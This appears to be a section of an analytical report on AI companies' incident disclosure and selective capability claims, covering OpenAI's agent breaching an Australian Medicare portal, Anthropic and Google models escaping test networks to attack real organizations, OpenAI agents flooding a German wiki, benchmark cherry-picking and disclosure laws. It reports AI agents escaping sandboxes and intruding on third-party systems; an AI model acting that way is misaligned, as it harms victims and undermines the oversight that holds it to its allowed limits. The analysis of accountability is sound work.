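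### Late discovery and withholding

A company may announce something late because it found out late, or because it kept quiet once it knew. Documents on an Australian health portal make it possible to measure both delays.

Early on June 19, 2026, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program. It read non-public files, though OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent reached patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by August 12, after searching old test and training runs. On September 10, OpenAI emailed the agency that runs the portal.

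Late discovery accounts for at most 54 of those 83 days, because OpenAI knew for at least the last 29. (Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts one more day because it mixes American and Australian dates.) OpenAI said it had been "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. That may be true, but OpenAI could have sent a short preliminary warning in August. The Australian government was slow too. OpenAI's message went to an inbox for public tips that staff checked once a day, and the prime minister's office didn't hear of it for nine days.

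Anthropic was late to disclose its models' break-ins almost entirely because it discovered them late. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Two days later Anthropic began searching its records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three real organizations, beginning in April. The models were supposed to attack fictional companies on a closed network, but someone had left the internet connection open.

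Anthropic published its findings within a week of starting the search. The two organizations it had managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. The dates are Anthropic's own, but they fit the public timing of OpenAI's disclosure. By these dates, the information had been in Anthropic's files for about three months and took about a day to find. Late discovery is partly a choice, because a company that does not search its records has no findings to withhold.

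Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May, in tests run by Irregular, an outside firm that had also run Anthropic's. Irregular says it notified the AI companies in late July, according to *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026). Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test* reports that Google told the three victims and federal authorities but chose not to tell the public. Google confirmed the intrusions on September 18, after questions from the *Wall Street Journal*. It reasoned that Gemini had done no damage, and compared the episode to a bug bounty, in which a company rewards researchers for reporting weaknesses. The comparison is weak because companies that offer bounties invite people to look for flaws, and these three had not invited Gemini.

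| Breaches | When they happened | When the company knew | When it told the victims | When the public knew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests | From April | July 24 | From July 27 | July 30 |
| Google's tests | May | Late July | By September 18 | September 18 |
| OpenAI and Medicare | June 19 | By August 12 | September 10 | September 24 |

OpenAI has also admitted withholding an incident. In the spring, its agents took over a dormant German wiki and filled it with posts. Outside researchers revealed this on September 4, and Reuters reported that OpenAI's leaders had known for weeks, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. OpenAI replied that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already described. CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*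 reports that OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents, including an intrusion into the software repository RubyGems, only after third parties reported them.

On September 16 OpenAI published rules for reporting such behavior, along with six cases. It conceded that its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models*. Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and cases needing a little more work within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Incidents that affect a third party, which matter most to outsiders, count as complex, and that probably explains why the Medicare breach was not among the six.

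### Accurate figures that mislead

Companies publish what their models can do more readily than they publish their accidents, but they choose which results to show. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation published two scores on the same day for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the foundation's set of interactive puzzles that people can solve. The model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard software and 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's features for managing the model's context.

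Both scores are accurate. The foundation treats 62.7% as the fair score to compare with other companies' models, and a reader who compared 99.9% with a rival's standard score would greatly overestimate Astra's lead. But a government judging what OpenAI can do internally should pay more attention to the 99.9%, because OpenAI would be using its own tools.

Private testing can inflate a score even when the published number is correct. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh and colleagues, 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, which publicly ranks models by having users vote between answers from two unnamed models. Some developers tested many variants privately and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants before it released Llama 4.

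If 27 variants are equally good and random error in each score has a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 20 points too high on average. Real variants differ, so the highest-scoring one may also be a better model, and votes cast after its release would gradually correct a lucky score. The ranking's operators replied that any developer was free to submit more variants, which addresses the complaint about fairness but not the upward bias in the highest score. Meta's top-ranked version of Llama 4 was also an experimental model tuned for conversation, which differed from the one Meta released.

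Outsiders have even less to check when a company measures its own research. Anthropic said in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February, and acknowledged that its own models had made the ratings. The increase is more informative than the 26% itself, but only if the raters and definitions stayed the same, because then any leniency would have raised the February figure too. OpenAI also relied on its own measurements when it announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern".

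### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million paid for

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a technical report on its V3 model. The report gave a training cost of about $5.6 million, based on 2.788 million hours of chip time at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. It stated that this figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure also excluded salaries and the price of buying the chips.

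In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model built on V3, and many news stories presented the $5.6 million as the cost of R1 or of DeepSeek's whole effort. On January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value as investors wondered whether AI developers would need so many of its chips. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, soon estimated that DeepSeek had spent more than $500 million on chips over its history, though outsiders could not confirm the estimate.

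The original figure is credible for what it measured. V3 uses 37 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, for each token, or fragment of text, that it processes. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By a standard rule of six operations per parameter per token, the run needed:

*6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion = about 3.3×10^24 operations*

Dividing this by the reported chip time gives about 3.3×10^14 operations per second for each chip, which is roughly a third of the chip's peak at 16-bit precision and well within what developers achieve. DeepSeek published the model, so anyone can count its parameters, but the amount of training text is the company's own claim.

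DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure covered one successful training run, but some people took it as the cost of catching up with American companies, whose budgets also included research, failures and buildings. This comparison made DeepSeek look far more efficient than it was, although DeepSeek had said what the figure left out.

### Why companies boast and stay silent

Exaggerating their capabilities helps AI companies attract investment. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) cites a report that California drew $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic. Appearing to be ahead also helps a company recruit, because researchers want to work where the best models are. Even a warning that a model is dangerous can serve as advertising, because it implies that the model is powerful. Khrushchev had similar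 reasons to exaggerate the size of his missile force, though he was trying to impress governments rather than investors and recruits.

Companies also have reasons to stay silent. A company that reveals a new training method helps its rivals, and one that reveals an accident may face regulators and lawsuits. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, partly over the Hugging Face attack, which OpenAI had disclosed itself. Other developers could conclude that disclosing an accident will hurt them, though being caught hiding one might hurt them more.

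These pressures can act on the same company at once, so it may advertise what a model can do while saying little about what the model did in testing. Outsiders therefore can't assume that a company always exaggerates or always conceals. A developer with a major advance might announce it to raise money or hide it to keep its lead, so silence is weak evidence of whether an advance exists.

Some reasons for secrecy are good. Announcing a breach before the victim has fixed the weakness could help other attackers. Anthropic withheld most of its transcripts to protect the organizations its models had attacked. Victims may also want secrecy. According to Information Age, Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the Medicare breach before the government was ready. These reasons justify a delay in publishing details, but they do not explain why OpenAI took at least four weeks to tell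 Australia that its portal had a security flaw.

### Is this deception?

In the terms used for states, most of these incidents were denial, because the companies stayed silent. Google's silence may also have misled people. Until September it was one of the few leading developers that had not reported a breach of this kind, so people could have concluded that its tests were safer. No public evidence shows that Google intended this. DeepSeek's readers also believed something false, but the report they were quoting contained the correction.

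California's complaint goes further, alleging that OpenAI "misled and endangered the public" by knowingly testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. The lawsuit is new and the allegation is unproven. "Selective disclosure" is a fairer term than "deception" for cases where nobody has shown an intent to mislead.

Whether an analyst calls a company's claims selective or deceptive affects how the analyst should treat the rest of the evidence. If the company only publishes its best results, an independent test will correct the impression, but a company that is deceiving people may also have prepared the sources they would check. An analyst who assumes deception whenever a figure is flattering may start dismissing true reports, as the CIA did with Nosenko, and would learn little from the accidents that companies disclose.

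### What disclosure laws require

California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026, and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), these developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish their safety rules and send the office a summary, usually every three months, of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries cover models that the public may never see.

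California's AI safety law defines a critical incident narrowly, mostly as one that involves death, injury, a catastrophic risk that has come about, or a model that deceives its own developer to get around safety controls. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the Hugging Face attack fell outside the law. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models in training and testing for attacks on other people's systems, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face it.

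California's AI safety law makes some omissions visible. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, complained in September that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including one on loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes this as a possible violation. Outsiders could notice the missing documents only because OpenAI had said in advance what it would publish.

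New York's RAISE Act requires incident reports within 72 hours, but it does not take effect until January 1, 2027, so it was still untested as of December 2026. OpenAI has signed a European Union code of practice that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web points out that the wiki episode does not clearly fit either category.

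Shorter reporting deadlines would help less than they appear to, because they run from when the company learns of an incident. If a five-day rule had applied to the Medicare breach and OpenAI had first learned of it on August 12, Australia would have heard 59 days after the intrusion instead of 83. To shorten the 54 days before that date, the law would have to make companies look for such incidents, as OpenAI's proposal for California would. The Californian and European reports also go to officials, so the public may hear nothing even when a company complies.

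### Whistleblowers, evaluators and leaks

Employees can report things that outside observers cannot see. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose catastrophic risks, and lets those employees sue. But the law mainly covers people whose job is to assess or manage such risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a breach may have to rely on older laws. The EU's AI Office has run an anonymous reporting channel since November 2025.

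AI companies have their own channels for reporting concerns. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) invites reports about AI safety, though it tells contract workers to go to their own employer first unless the matter is an emergency or involves OpenAI's employees. When someone reports a concern internally, the company decides whether to tell anyone outside.

Outside evaluators can look at the records. In its later account of the breaches, Anthropic says it has given METR, an independent evaluation group, access to transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much more access than the American scientists got at Dimona. However, the agreement initially lasts eight weeks, and METR can continue only with Anthropic's consent.

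A mistake by one outside evaluator can affect several developers at once. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* reports that a wider search raised Anthropic's count to four incidents, all in tests built by the same outside partner. Irregular also knew about Google's breaches for weeks before the public did, so hiring an outside evaluator does not ensure that anyone else will learn what it finds.

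Journalists, victims and independent researchers revealed much of what the companies had not disclosed. The *Wall Street Journal* forced Google's confirmation, and the best dates for the Medicare breach come from documents that an Australian senator requested. These sources are valuable because the developers do not control them, but they depend on someone outside noticing that something is wrong. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the German wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade before OpenAI's agents added roughly 17,000 posts. On a busy site, the same posts might have passed for ordinary traffic. The researchers rebuilt the deleted pages from the wiki's edit history.
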